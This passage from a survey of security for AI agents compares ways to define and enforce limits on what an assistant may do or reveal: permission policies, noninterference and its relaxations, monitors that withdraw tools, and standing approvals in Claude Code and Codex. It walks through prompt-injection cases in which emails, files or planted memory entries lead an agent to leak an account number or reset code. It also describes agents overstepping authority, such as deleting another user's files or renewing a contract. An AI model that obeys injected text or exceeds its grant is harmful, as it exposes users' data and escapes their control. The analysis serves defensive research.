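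Inference errors are harder to find, because nobody has written down G(q). Progent's solver compares one written policy with another, and *Trident*'s machine-checked proofs concern the monitor, so neither can show that a policy matches what the user meant. Tu and Tu cite the AuthBench benchmark, on which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks did not need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) discusses a similar finding and concludes that the problem is not simply a setting that is too strict or too lax. Making every policy stricter would block more legitimate work and might not remove the unneeded permissions.

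Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Listing permitted tool calls is a different task, so policy writers may do much better. Sapien's policies were sometimes too strict for mundane reasons. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as written in the request, but the database had "London Luxury".

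But loosely written policies account for only 1.8% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out on AgentDojo, and 16% of those on Toolathlon. Most of the rest depended on the meaning of text, such as whether an email faithfully summarised a document. Sapien can ask a language model such questions, but the security tests assumed that an attacker could fool the model. In these cases, P would differ from G(q) even if the policy writer understood Alice perfectly, because a fixed rule cannot express what she meant.

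There may also be no single correct policy for a request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan the agent chooses. Alice's deposit might be in the booking file, next to her account number, and also in a receipt that the hall emailed her. The agent could answer Dana from either one, but a policy that lets it read the booking file exposes the account number unnecessarily. The policy writer would have to compare the plans to find which one needs the least access.

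*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many researchers now work on generating policies, but that current benchmarks measure completed tasks and successful attacks, not excess permissions. A policy that let the assistant write to everyone in Alice's address book would therefore score as well as one that let it write only to Dana, unless a test attack used one of the other addresses.

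## Defining security by what an attacker can learn

The policies described so far specify which calls an agent may make. Another approach is to define security by the outcome. An attacker who sees what the agent sends out should learn nothing about Alice's private data, whatever calls the agent makes. This definition can be stated without listing the tools or explaining why the model acted as it did. But its standard form, from 1982, is too strict for many useful agents, and researchers have proposed several ways to relax it.

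### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for computers shared by several groups of people. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For every possible sequence of commands, the second group must see the same results whether the full sequence runs or the first group's commands are removed first.

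Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition in symbols. Let α be a sequence of commands, and let a be one further command, issued by user v. Let test(α, a) be the output that v receives, and let purge(α, v) be α without the commands of anyone who must not interfere with v. The system is secure if, for every α and a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, v), a)

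Suppose Alice saves a large file on a shared computer, and a guest then checks how much disk space is left. The guest can't open her file, but the amount of free space reveals something about its size, so the system is insecure by this definition. A rule about who may open which file would miss this. Rushby objects to defining security by such rules because they describe a mechanism, and a system can follow them exactly and still be obviously insecure.

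The 1982 model assumes that all sensitive information arrives through commands, according to Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides. Alice's secrets are already in her mail and files when her assistant starts work. For agents, it is therefore easier to compare runs that have different secrets. Let Act(r) be the content that the attacker supplies in run r, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. The agent has noninterference if, for any two runs r₁ and r₂ that differ only in Alice's secrets and the attacker's content,

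Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) ⇒ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

Suppose Alice's assistant answers emailed meeting requests from anyone, including strangers, with the times she is free. In one run she is free on Tuesday, and in the other she is not. The same stranger sends the same request in both runs and receives different replies. The assistant therefore fails the test by doing what Alice set it up to do. It could pass only by sending replies that do not depend on her calendar, and those replies would be useless.

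Security engineers had this problem long before AI agents existed. Rushby describes a device that encrypts the body of each message but leaves the header readable so that the network can deliver it. The private side of the device necessarily affects the public side. Rushby's solution is a version of noninterference that lets information pass only through named components, here the encryption unit and the bypass for headers. Deciding what those components may let through is a separate problem, and it is most of the difficulty with Alice's assistant, where the component would be a language model that has read her mail.

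### Declassification

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information under a rule about what may be released. Let Sec(r) be the secrets in run r, and let δ be a function that picks out the part the agent may reveal. The condition becomes

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and δ(Sec(r₁)) = δ(Sec(r₂)) ⇒ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

For the calendar assistant, δ could give the hours when Alice is free. If her free hours are the same in two runs, the stranger must see the same reply in both, even if she has a doctor's appointment in one and a job interview in the other. The definition is equivalent to noninterference if δ reveals nothing. If δ reveals everything, any agent whose behaviour depends only on its inputs satisfies the definition.

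Someone has to write δ for each task. It would let the agent reveal free hours in response to a meeting request, the deposit in response to Dana's question, and nothing when summarizing an email. Like other policies written for a single task, δ may not match what Alice meant. Dongol also points out that a release policy describes what the agent may reveal, but not what a prompt injection adds.

A stricter version, robust declassification, requires that an attacker cannot influence what the agent releases. The calendar assistant fails this test too, because a stranger's email determines whether the assistant sends out the free hours. To make it pass, a developer would have to declare that the assistant's check for a meeting request is trustworthy, even though the stranger wrote the text being checked.

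### Comparing an agent with a version that ignores injections

Dongol avoids writing δ by comparing the agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted content. The method applies to agents in which a trusted planner reads the user's request and fixes a plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. The model then carries out the steps that need language, such as summarising an email. If the model obeys an injected instruction, the agent makes a call that is not in the plan. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor.

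A leak is a pair of runs of one agent, with secrets σ₁ and σ₂, such that

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The definition compares two runs because one message is not enough to tell whether its content depended on a secret. An agent that sends "4417" reveals nothing about Alice's account number if it would have sent "4417" whatever the number was.

The real agent has relative security if it leaks only what the reference agent can also leak. If an attacker can distinguish the secrets σ₁ and σ₂ by watching the real agent, the attacker must also be able to distinguish them by watching two runs of the reference agent. These runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones, but the attacker may send the reference agent a different email. The idea comes from research on processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next.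 A program was secure in this sense if the guessing revealed nothing that running the instructions in order would not reveal.

Three small examples show how the definition works:

- **Leaky Summariser:** This is the email-summary attack, in which the injected web fetch carries Alice's account number. With two different account numbers and the same email, the attacker receives two different requests. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it has no matching leak and the real agent fails.
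- **Meeting Reply:** Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an instruction to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. The reference agent would ignore that email, but it would send the same calendar in reply to a genuine request. The attacker has gained nothing that was not already available, so the agent passes against this attack.
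- **Reset Code:** The agent also holds a password reset code from another task, and the attacker's email tells it to include the code in its reply. No email would get the reference agent to do so, so the real agent fails.

Engineers can also turn each failure into a concrete test by running the agent on the same email with two different secrets and comparing what the attacker sees. The table compares the verdicts under the three definitions.

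| Agent | Noninterference | Declassification, with a suitable policy for the task | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Meeting Reply | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reset Code | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Declassification and relative security give the same verdict on each of the three agents, but relative security gets its release policy from the plan. The verdict on Meeting Reply also shows how relative security differs from a definition based on authority. Alice authorised replies to people who requested a meeting, and the attacker had not requested one. The agent therefore exceeded its authority, even though the attacker learned nothing more than a polite request would have revealed.

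### The fence theorem

As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Dongol calls this a fence. The fence theorem states that every plan then has relative security, whatever single calls the attacker tries to inject. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait. Every other step is the same in both runs. The attacker therefore sees the same messages, and the proof does not need to be redone for each plan.

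The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The software runs the plan exactly as written. Every tool call and every read of untrusted content passes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see denials.
- Each injection makes one call, and only to a tool that the fence withdraws.
- When the model obeys an injection does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. A real model has read the secrets, so this may not hold.
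- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The comparison also covers only runs in which the same number of visible calls occurs between reads. An agent that gives away a secret by sending either one message or two could therefore pass.

The limit on injections matters because some attacks need no extra call. Suppose the plan is to send the attacker's email back with an acknowledgement, and an injected program replaces the stored email with Alice's account number. The plan's own send call then sends the number to the attacker. Discarding the injected program's changes prevents this, as long as the fence also covers the program's reads and calls.

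Withdrawing the send tool after the agent reads an email but before it opens a secret file may be too late. The agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and an injection in the email could make it send that data before the tool is withdrawn.

An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the prompt, the model may then follow instructions in that email. Clearing the prompt first is safer, but it fails if the agent has a long-term memory. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, an attacker used a web page or document to plant an instruction in the memory, which was loaded into every later conversation. Dongol shows that a fence protects against a simplified version of this attack only if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted content rather than as part of a fresh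 session.

The fence can also prevent useful work. Alice can still get a summary, because that plan never needs to fetch a page. But if she wants a reply to Dana, the assistant has to send a message after reading untrusted mail, and by then the monitor has withdrawn the send tool. Alice's approval could let the reply through, but the protection would then depend on whether she approves the tool or the exact message.

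Relative security does not measure the agent's lost ability to reply, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and cannot reply either. Even a monitor that denies every tool call meets the definition, so engineers have to measure completed tasks separately.

Removing a permission can make a secure agent insecure under this definition. Suppose an agent emails a report to an attacker as planned, and an injection makes it send the same report through a web fetch too. The agent passes because the reference agent also reveals the report. If an administrator then removes the email tool, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the web fetch counts as a leak. The agent now fails, even though the attacker learns no more than before.

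### When one guess excuses the whole secret

The basic definition has a more serious weakness. Suppose that in each run the reference agent accepts one guess at Alice's four-digit PIN and replies "yes" or "no". If an injection makes the real agent send the attacker the PIN itself, the real agent still meets the definition, although it should clearly fail.

The real agent sends different messages for any two different PINs, such as 1111 and 2222, which is a leak. The reference agent has the same leak, because if the attacker guesses 1111, it answers "yes" for the first PIN and "no" for the second. This works for any pair of PINs, because the attacker can always guess one of them.

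A real attacker has to guess without knowing which PINs are being compared. One guess at a random PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and on average it reveals about 0.0015 of the PIN's 13.3 bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Dongol repairs this with uniform relative security. Before anyone chooses the secrets, a fixed function α must turn the attacker's input to the real agent into the input for the reference agent. For each leak of the real agent, with runs r₁ and r₂, there must be a matching leak of the reference agent, with runs v₁ and v₂, such that

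Act(v₁) = α(Act(r₁)) and Act(v₂) = α(Act(r₂))

In the PIN example, α must choose one guess. If it chooses 1111, the reference agent answers "no" whether the PIN is 2222 or 3333, while the real agent reveals which it is, so the agent now fails, as it should. Meeting Reply still passes, because α can replace the attacker's instruction with the same meeting request whatever is in Alice's calendar. The fence theorem also holds under the uniform version, so adopting it sacrifices little.

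Another theorem shows that if the reference agent reveals at most δ in total, a relatively secure agent also reveals at most δ. This bound is useful for the meeting assistant, where δ is the calendar. It doesn't help with the PIN, because δ has to allow for every possible guess. Any two PINs can be told apart by some guess, so δ must include the whole PIN.

### Agents and attacks outside the definition

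Relative security covers only leaks, so an agent can pass even if an attacker controls what it does. An injection that gets the assistant to delete Alice's mail reveals nothing about her secrets, and neither does the hidden line that gets it to choose the £499 caterer. The definition also excludes mistakes in the plan, because if the planner picks the wrong Mike, the reference agent writes to the wrong Mike too.

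The definition also excludes a very common design, in which the model chooses every tool call. The agent loop in Codex works this way, as does Alice's assistant in the errand about the hall. Neither fixes a plan before it reads untrusted content, so Dongol has no reference agent to compare them with.

One could try to build a reference agent from the same model by removing the injected instructions from its input, but someone would then have to decide which parts of Dana's email were instructions and which were ordinary questions. This is the instruction attribution problem, which Siu and colleagues left to an oracle. Relative security avoids it only because the plan already specifies what the agent should do.

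### A noninterference theorem for agents that write code

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference that doesn't require a fixed plan. They present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, and their theorem covers every program in it, including agents that generate and run code. They note that of the earlier systems, CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and FIDES, which also tracks labels on data, has one only for a particular agent loop.

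Every value in LLMbda carries a label that marks it as secret, untrusted, both or neither. The conversation with the model also has a label, as the agent's working memory does in Tether. If the conversation contains a secret, the model's later replies are labelled secret too. A tool can check labels before it acts. For example, a payment tool can refuse an account number that came from an untrusted web page.

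The theorem has to allow for two complications. Models answer at random, and a program may never finish, for example because a label check has stopped it. Let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result when Alice's secret has one value or another. Ordinary noninterference would require μ = ν. LLMbda guarantees only that there is some ω, with probabilities adding up to at most 1, such that for every result x

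μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x)

Suppose the agent sends "done" with probability 0.9 for one secret and 0.6 for the other, and otherwise never finishes. The definition allows this because ω can give "done" a probability of 0.9. It doesn't allow the agent to send "yes" with probability 0.9 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.9 for the other, because the probabilities in ω would have to add up to at least 1.8, and their total can't exceed 1. A secret can therefore affect whether the agent finishes, but it can't otherwise change the visible result. For programs that always finish, μ and ν must be equal.

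The calendar assistant would still fail if Alice's calendar were labelled secret and a stranger's reply had to be public, so someone would have to permit an exception. The language has an explicit operation, called endorsement, for marking untrusted data as trusted. Because the operation is explicit, exceptions are easier to find and review. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets. The theorem also holds with the secrecy and trust labels swapped, so a version of the language could release secrets without weakening its protection against untrusted data.

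Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't show whether the instructions in such a file are honest.

Banning endorsement blocks that attack, but it also prevents some legitimate work. In 48 runs without an attack, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Labels also explain only part of the high success rate in blocking attacks, because in about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed a call that the agent's plan would never contain. The tested agent wrote its plan before seeing real data, so its results are weaker evidence about an agent that chooses each call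 as it goes.

### Noninterference with permitted influence

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define security by forbidden events, which can include actions as well as leaks. Let Bad be such an event, for example revealing another customer's data or choosing a forbidden tool. Let L(o) be the part of untrusted content o that may influence the agent. If o is the attacker's content and o₀ is harmless content, the definition requires

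|Pr(Bad given o) − Pr(Bad given o₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(o) = L(o₀)

The attacker can therefore change the probability of a forbidden event by at most ε. The definition can cover an injection that deletes mail, whether or not the agent has a fixed plan. Alpay and Alpay also describe an ideal agent that receives the user's instruction and only L(o) from the untrusted content. This resembles Dongol's reference agent, except that a developer has to specify L instead of relying on a plan.

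L is hard to define. If Alice wants a summary of a document, its contents have to influence the result. But if L(o) contains every word, then L(o) = L(o₀) only when the two documents are identical, so every agent passes. A useful L must keep the information in the document and leave out any instructions to the agent, which requires the same distinction between data and instructions that language models cannot reliably make.

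The experiments in AgentSecBench avoid this difficulty by using exact markers, such as an invented secret or the name of a forbidden tool. They included 576 runs on two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Without a defence, the models revealed another customer's secret in 3 of 16 attacks. Marking the boundaries of untrusted text and stating that it was data raised this to 9 of 16. When software removed the other customer's records before the model saw them, no secrets leaked.

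Sixteen attacks on such small models are not enough to show that boundary markers usually make things worse. The result for removing the records is easier to generalise, since a model can't copy a secret it has never received, though it might guess one. Passing the test still doesn't prove noninterference, because the test would miss an agent that reveals a secret in different words or takes a harmful action that has no marker.

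The definitions differ in what someone has to specify and which agents they cover:

| Definition | What someone must specify | Can the calendar assistant pass? | Does it cover hijacking without a leak? | Can the model choose every call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference for secrets | Which data is secret | No | No | Yes |
| Declassification | What each task may reveal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative security | A plan for each task | Yes | No | No |
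| LLMbda | Labels, tool checks and exceptions | Only with an exception for the calendar | Yes, except where endorsement allows it | Yes |
| AgentSecBench | Forbidden events and permitted influence | Yes, if releasing the calendar is not forbidden | Yes, if the action is forbidden | Yes |

Alice could apply relative security to her errand by having a planner write the steps in advance. A plan that lets the agent answer any question from Dana using the booking file would be flexible, but anyone writing from Dana's address could then get the account number by asking for it. If an attacker took over Dana's account and extracted the number with an injection, the agent would still meet the definition, because the reference agent would have revealed the number too. The same injection would count as a leak if the plan allowed only the deposit and the hall's capacity into the reply. But the planner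 would then have to foresee both of Dana's questions before reading her email.

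## What a standing approval covers

Alice can approve her assistant's reply to Dana so the monitor lets it through. If she also chooses "don't ask again", she gives a standing approval, and the monitor has to determine which later messages it covers. She saw only one message, to one person about one party. She may have meant to allow any message to Dana, all mail, or only messages like that one.

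### What an approval can fix

An approval can fix the tool, its arguments, the purpose, the duration and the number of uses. The recipient and the amount are usually the most important arguments. The agent, or anyone who has influenced it, chooses whatever the approval leaves open.

Suppose Alice approves tool T until time e, for at most n uses, with a condition R on the arguments. The monitor allows a call c at time t if

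tool(c) = T, R(args(c)) is true, t ≤ e and k < n

where k is the number of calls the assistant has already made under this approval. R might require one exact message, or only that the recipient is Bob, or that the price is under £500.

The monitor can check all of this with the call, a clock and a counter. The formula leaves out purpose because a tool call contains no reliable record of it, and a hijacked model can output a false reason for the call.

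A limit on the number of uses restricts how many messages an agent sends but not what they contain, so the protection it gives depends on which call comes first. In one of Dongol's examples, a monitor allows one outgoing message per run. The attacker's email requests a meeting and also tells the model to send a password reset code. The model obeys before the software sends the planned reply, so the attacker gets the code, and the monitor then blocks the reply because the one allowed message has already gone out. The limit works in a second example, where the planned message goes out before the agent reads any untrusted mail.

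An expiry date leaves less time for circumstances to change while an approval is in force. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends time-limited grants over permanently expanding an agent's authority. It also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate steps. A token, the digital pass that one service issues for use at another, may remain valid after the task has ended, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

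### Approving a tool and approving a call

Dongol compares two kinds of approval in two examples, Tool Approval and Call Approval. In both, an agent runs an endless loop in which it reads an email, receives a reply that Alice has approved, and sends the reply. Its memory also holds a private value, s, that the plan never sends.

In Tool Approval, Alice's approval lets the next send call through, whatever the message contains. Suppose an attacker's email tells the model to send the private data s, and the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the software sends it. The monitor allows the injected message, and the attacker receives s. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's own reply. An agent that ignored injections would not have sent s, so this agent fails the test of relative security.

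In Call Approval, the monitor stores the exact arguments that Alice approved and allows one send call with those arguments. The injected call can then succeed only if the private value happens to equal her reply.

| Private value | Injected call | Planned reply | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reply | Denied | Allowed | The reply, at the planned step |
| Equals the reply | Allowed | Denied, because the approval is used up | The reply, one step early |

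An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages sees no difference between the two cases. Dongol proves that the agent is secure against such an attacker for every injected instruction to send a message, provided the model does not keep obeying injections forever. The agent eventually sends every approved reply and nothing else. This is clearly better for Alice than the fence, which would also have stopped the reply to Dana.

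An attacker who can also see timing can tell the two cases apart and so learn whether s equals Alice's reply. The leak is tiny in this example. If s is a four-digit PIN, the attacker learns only whether a single guess, which Alice chose, is correct. But a different injection might make the model reveal more through timing, so a developer with valuable secrets should not ignore it. Releasing approved messages at fixed times should hide the difference, though it adds some delay.

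The theorem is also limited in practice because it treats the approved reply as trusted input, as if Alice had written it herself. In many products, the model drafts the reply after reading untrusted mail, and the user approves the draft. If the draft contains Alice's account number and she overlooks it, the monitor will send the number because she approved the draft.

### How deployed agents store approvals

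Many products ask about one call and then store an approval that covers a larger class of calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 production systems that pause to ask the user and found that most ask about a single command or call. Some ask about the tool instead of the literal command. Others, including Codex, also ask the user to expand the agent's access in a specific way.

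According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, a user can turn one approval into a lasting rule. When the agent asks to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`, the user can approve it once or choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers the test command with any options. Claude Code saves this rule for the whole project and applies it in future sessions. It also saves approvals to fetch web pages from a particular domain, but approval to edit files ends with the session.

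The position of the asterisk can greatly change what a rule allows. For git, a program that tracks versions of files, `git log *` allows only commands that display a project's history, whereas `git *` allows everything the program can do. OpenAI's *Rules*, a documentation page for Codex, describes a similar system that stores the opening words of an approved command. A rule can allow matching commands, forbid them or prompt the user each time, and if several rules match, the strictest applies. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to approve precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, and to avoid approving broad ones such as `python`. A rule that allows `python` leaves very little for the monitor to check, because the command can run any Python program.

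Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the permission prompt can show the user everything the new rule would allow. That is a good principle, but a command's text does not show what the command will do later. For example, a developer who chooses "don't ask again" for a test command also approves running any tests that colleagues add afterward.

A standing approval for a sequence of actions can also end up allowing one of them without the others. If a user gives a standing approval to two commands joined in one line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. In Anthropic's example, the line checks the state of the project and then runs the tests, and the saved rule allows the tests regardless of what comes before them. This is harmless for tests, but approving a sequence does not generally mean approving each part on its own. Alice might let her assistant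 remove the phone numbers from the guest list and then mail the list to the hall, but she would not want it to mail the list without removing the numbers.

Other systems store much narrower approvals, or exclude some actions from standing approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for businesses that saves a snapshot of the proposed call, including the tool, its parameters and the particular people or records they refer to. Once the call is approved, the software resumes from the snapshot, so the agent can't change the parameters while waiting for approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where, by default, agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's permissions. They must also ask before submitting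 a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

| Stored approval | What it fixes | What it leaves open | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command | The project and part of the command | Remaining options, purpose, number of uses | When the user removes the rule |
| Claude Code, web page | The domain | The page, purpose, number of uses | When the user removes the rule |
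| Codex, shell command | The opening words of the command | Remaining options, purpose, number of uses | When the user removes the rule |
| *Agent-First Tool API* | The tool, its parameters and what they refer to | Purpose | After the approved call |

None of these approvals locks in the purpose. The snapshot comes closest, because the approver sees a particular call in its setting, but it locks in only the call. If the hall raises its deposit while a payment is awaiting approval, the software will still send the old amount once the payment is approved.

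### Four readings of one approval

Suppose Alice's assistant shows her a draft message telling Bob that the party starts at seven, and she answers "yes, and don't ask again". Her approval could cover any use of the same tool, only calls with the same arguments, anything with the same purpose, or whatever she would have approved if asked. The table applies each reading to actions the assistant might take next.

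| Next action | Same tool | Same arguments | Same purpose | Would have approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail Bob that the party now starts at eight | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Mail Bob the first message again an hour later | Yes | Yes | No, he already knows | Probably not |
| Mail Bob the booking file | Yes | No | Depends on how one describes the purpose | Depends on why he needs it |
| Mail a stranger the start time | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
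| Tell Bob the new time with a text-message tool | No | No | Yes | Probably |

The first reading is too broad, since Alice saw a message to Bob and would be surprised to learn she had approved mail to strangers. The second is too narrow for a standing approval, because people rarely need to send the same message twice. It can also be too broad, because if the approved call pays an invoice, an identical second call pays it again. An approval of exact arguments therefore also needs a limit on the number of uses.

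A rule that fixes only the recipient would handle most of these cases well. It would allow the news about eight o'clock and block the message to the stranger. But it would also allow the booking file, which contains Alice's account number. The monitor could treat an attachment as a separate argument and require Alice's approval for each new file, but she would then have to approve the file even if Bob was sharing the cost and only needed the receipt.

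The purpose reading seems closer to how people give permission, but what it covers depends on how someone describes the purpose. Alice's purpose could be to tell Bob when the party starts, to keep him informed about the party, or to organise the party. The booking file falls outside the first description, and perhaps inside the other two. Alice never chose among them, because she only answered a question about one message.

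The last reading is closest to what Alice wants, but her answer depends on which facts the question includes. She might say yes to "May I send Bob the booking?" and no to "May I send Bob a file containing your account number?" The reading therefore has to use the answer she would give if she knew the relevant facts. Software also has to predict that answer, since she never gave it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a model that reviews tool calls in the user's place, and warns that the model may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

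Sometimes the conversation doesn't show whether an approval covers an action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three programming agents 128 software maintenance tasks. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the scope that the benchmark's reference answers allowed, and 132 of these broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting another user's files. The reference answer permitted deleting only the requester's own files, but the request did not say so.

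A reviewer can't infer a rule like that from the request, and in some teams it would be wrong, because colleagues clean up after each other. But the missing rules were short. Yang and colleagues wrote eight statements that specified the permitted environment and owner, and usually the software component. Combined with the original requests, these statements were enough to correctly label all 389 observed pairs of request and target. Evidently, a few well-chosen details can define the scope of some routine work. However, they derived the statements from the reference answers, whereas a user would have to think of them in advance.

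### When the approved tool changes

Even "the same tool" can be ambiguous. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a company approves a connector (a link to an outside service) that can only read data, and a later update lets it write data as well. If the company's rule identifies the connector by name, the old approval may also cover writing, which wasn't possible when the connector was reviewed. Claude Code's rules can similarly cover every tool from a named server, so such a rule would presumably also cover any tool the server's operator adds later.

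A monitor could instead tie the approval to one version of the tool. Any update would then cancel the approval, even a spelling correction, and users would face many pointless requests to approve the tool again. OpenAI recommends blocking only the newly exposed actions until the person responsible for the connector reviews them. This works when the tool lists its actions accurately and the software can compare the old list with the new one. It doesn't help if an existing action starts to behave differently under the same description. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats changes in tool behaviour as an open problem and suggests combining analysis of the program with records of what it did and comparisons across versions.

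### Paying an invoice and renewing a contract

OpenAI's subscription example is a harder test because the agent would renew the document-signing subscription with the same tool it uses to pay approved invoices. The vendor and the amount may also both be within the company's limits.

A rule based on the tool, the vendor and the amount therefore allows the renewal. The purpose reading may allow it too, because the renewal helps the agent process invoices. Siu and colleagues have the same problem when they test action alignment by whether an action serves the objective. Almost any useful step could pass, including buying a faster computer or hiring an accountant. OpenAI uses a narrower test, asking whether the renewal is part of the task the agent received. Unlike paying an invoice the company already owes, renewing a subscription creates a new obligation.

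The guide compares the agent with an employee and a conventional program. An employee would recognise the new commitment and refer it to someone else. A conventional program would stop, because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent can work out that a renewal would be useful, but may not recognise that someone else should decide.

This example also counts against the last of the four readings. The finance manager might well have approved the renewal. But a company that reserves contracts for its managers wants a manager to make the decision, even if the agent can correctly predict the answer. The manager might have compared prices or asked for better terms. The agent needs actual approval for actions like this, however confident anyone is about the answer.

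### What agency law adds

Lawyers had to decide what a general instruction covers long before AI agents existed. Under section 2.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it to act that way. That belief must accord with what the principal has communicated to the agent. Under section 2.02, the authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when it decides how to act.

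If Alice tells a human assistant to keep Bob informed about the party, the assistant has express authority to write to him. The assistant also has implied authority to look up his address, because writing to him requires it. But an assistant who had seen the account number in the booking file would probably realise that Alice wouldn't want Bob to have it. The assistant would then lack authority to send him the file, even though Alice never prohibited it.

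This test combines the last two readings and improves on both. Under it, authority depends on the principal's objectives and on what the agent should reasonably understand about her wishes. Instructions from strangers are excluded, since a planted line in an email is not a communication from Alice. Authority also depends on the circumstances at the time of the act. Under Section 3.09, it can end when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If Alice cancels the party, an assistant who knows this should stop sending out the start time, even though no one has withdrawn the approval.

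The Restatement's commentary also covers a situation close to the subscription renewal. It advises an agent to doubt its authority to do something with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal ordered. A clerk told to pay approved invoices would therefore have good reason to ask before signing a contract.

The law applies only partly to software. It assumes a person who shares the principal's general understanding of the world, can notice when something is odd and may be liable for exceeding authority. A stranger's text can mislead a language model about what Alice wants, even if the model is well informed about contracts. Courts also apply the test afterwards, with witnesses and documents, while a monitor must decide before the tool call runs. If the monitor allowed whatever the agent "reasonably believes" Alice wants, the model would again be guarding itself.

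Legal responsibility is also a separate question. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so Alice's assistant is not her agent in the legal sense. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

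A principal can be bound by an act it did not authorise. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, this can happen if the principal's own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If a company connects its invoice agent to a vendor's renewal page, the vendor might argue that the company had invited it to accept the agent's orders. A court could then hold the company to the contract to protect the vendor's reliance, even though the renewal violated the security policy that protects the company's control over its own commitments.

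### Exact approvals, bounded grants and asking again

European Union rules for online payments require exact approval, essentially as Call Approval does. The second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, and its technical standards require banks to link a customer's authentication of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. If either changes, the authentication code is no longer valid.

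The drawback is that the customer has to authenticate each payment, so an agent working overnight would have to wait until morning. The standards therefore allow exceptions. Banks may skip the check for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, for payees the customer has put on a trusted list, and for payments of up to €30 within cumulative limits. Each exception relaxes some dimensions of the approval and keeps others fixed. Approval for a series, for example, can be used repeatedly, but only for the same amount and payee.

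Fixing the amount and payee is not enough in the subscription case, because a manager who sees only a familiar vendor and an acceptable sum might authenticate the payment without realising that it renews a contract. An exact approval protects the company only if the person giving it can see what makes the action important. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.

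The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, combines exact approvals with bounded grants. Both are mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. Google's example is an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale, when waiting for approval could mean missing them.

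A bounded grant lets the agent choose freely within set limits. Alice's instruction to book any caterer for less than £500 is one example, and the £499 booking that a caterer steered her assistant into making was within its limit. A signature would show that Alice set the limit, but not who chose the caterer. She can still calculate her greatest possible loss, because an agent allowed n payments of at most m each can spend no more than n × m. There is no comparable limit on disclosing information, because a single message can reveal everything in the booking file.

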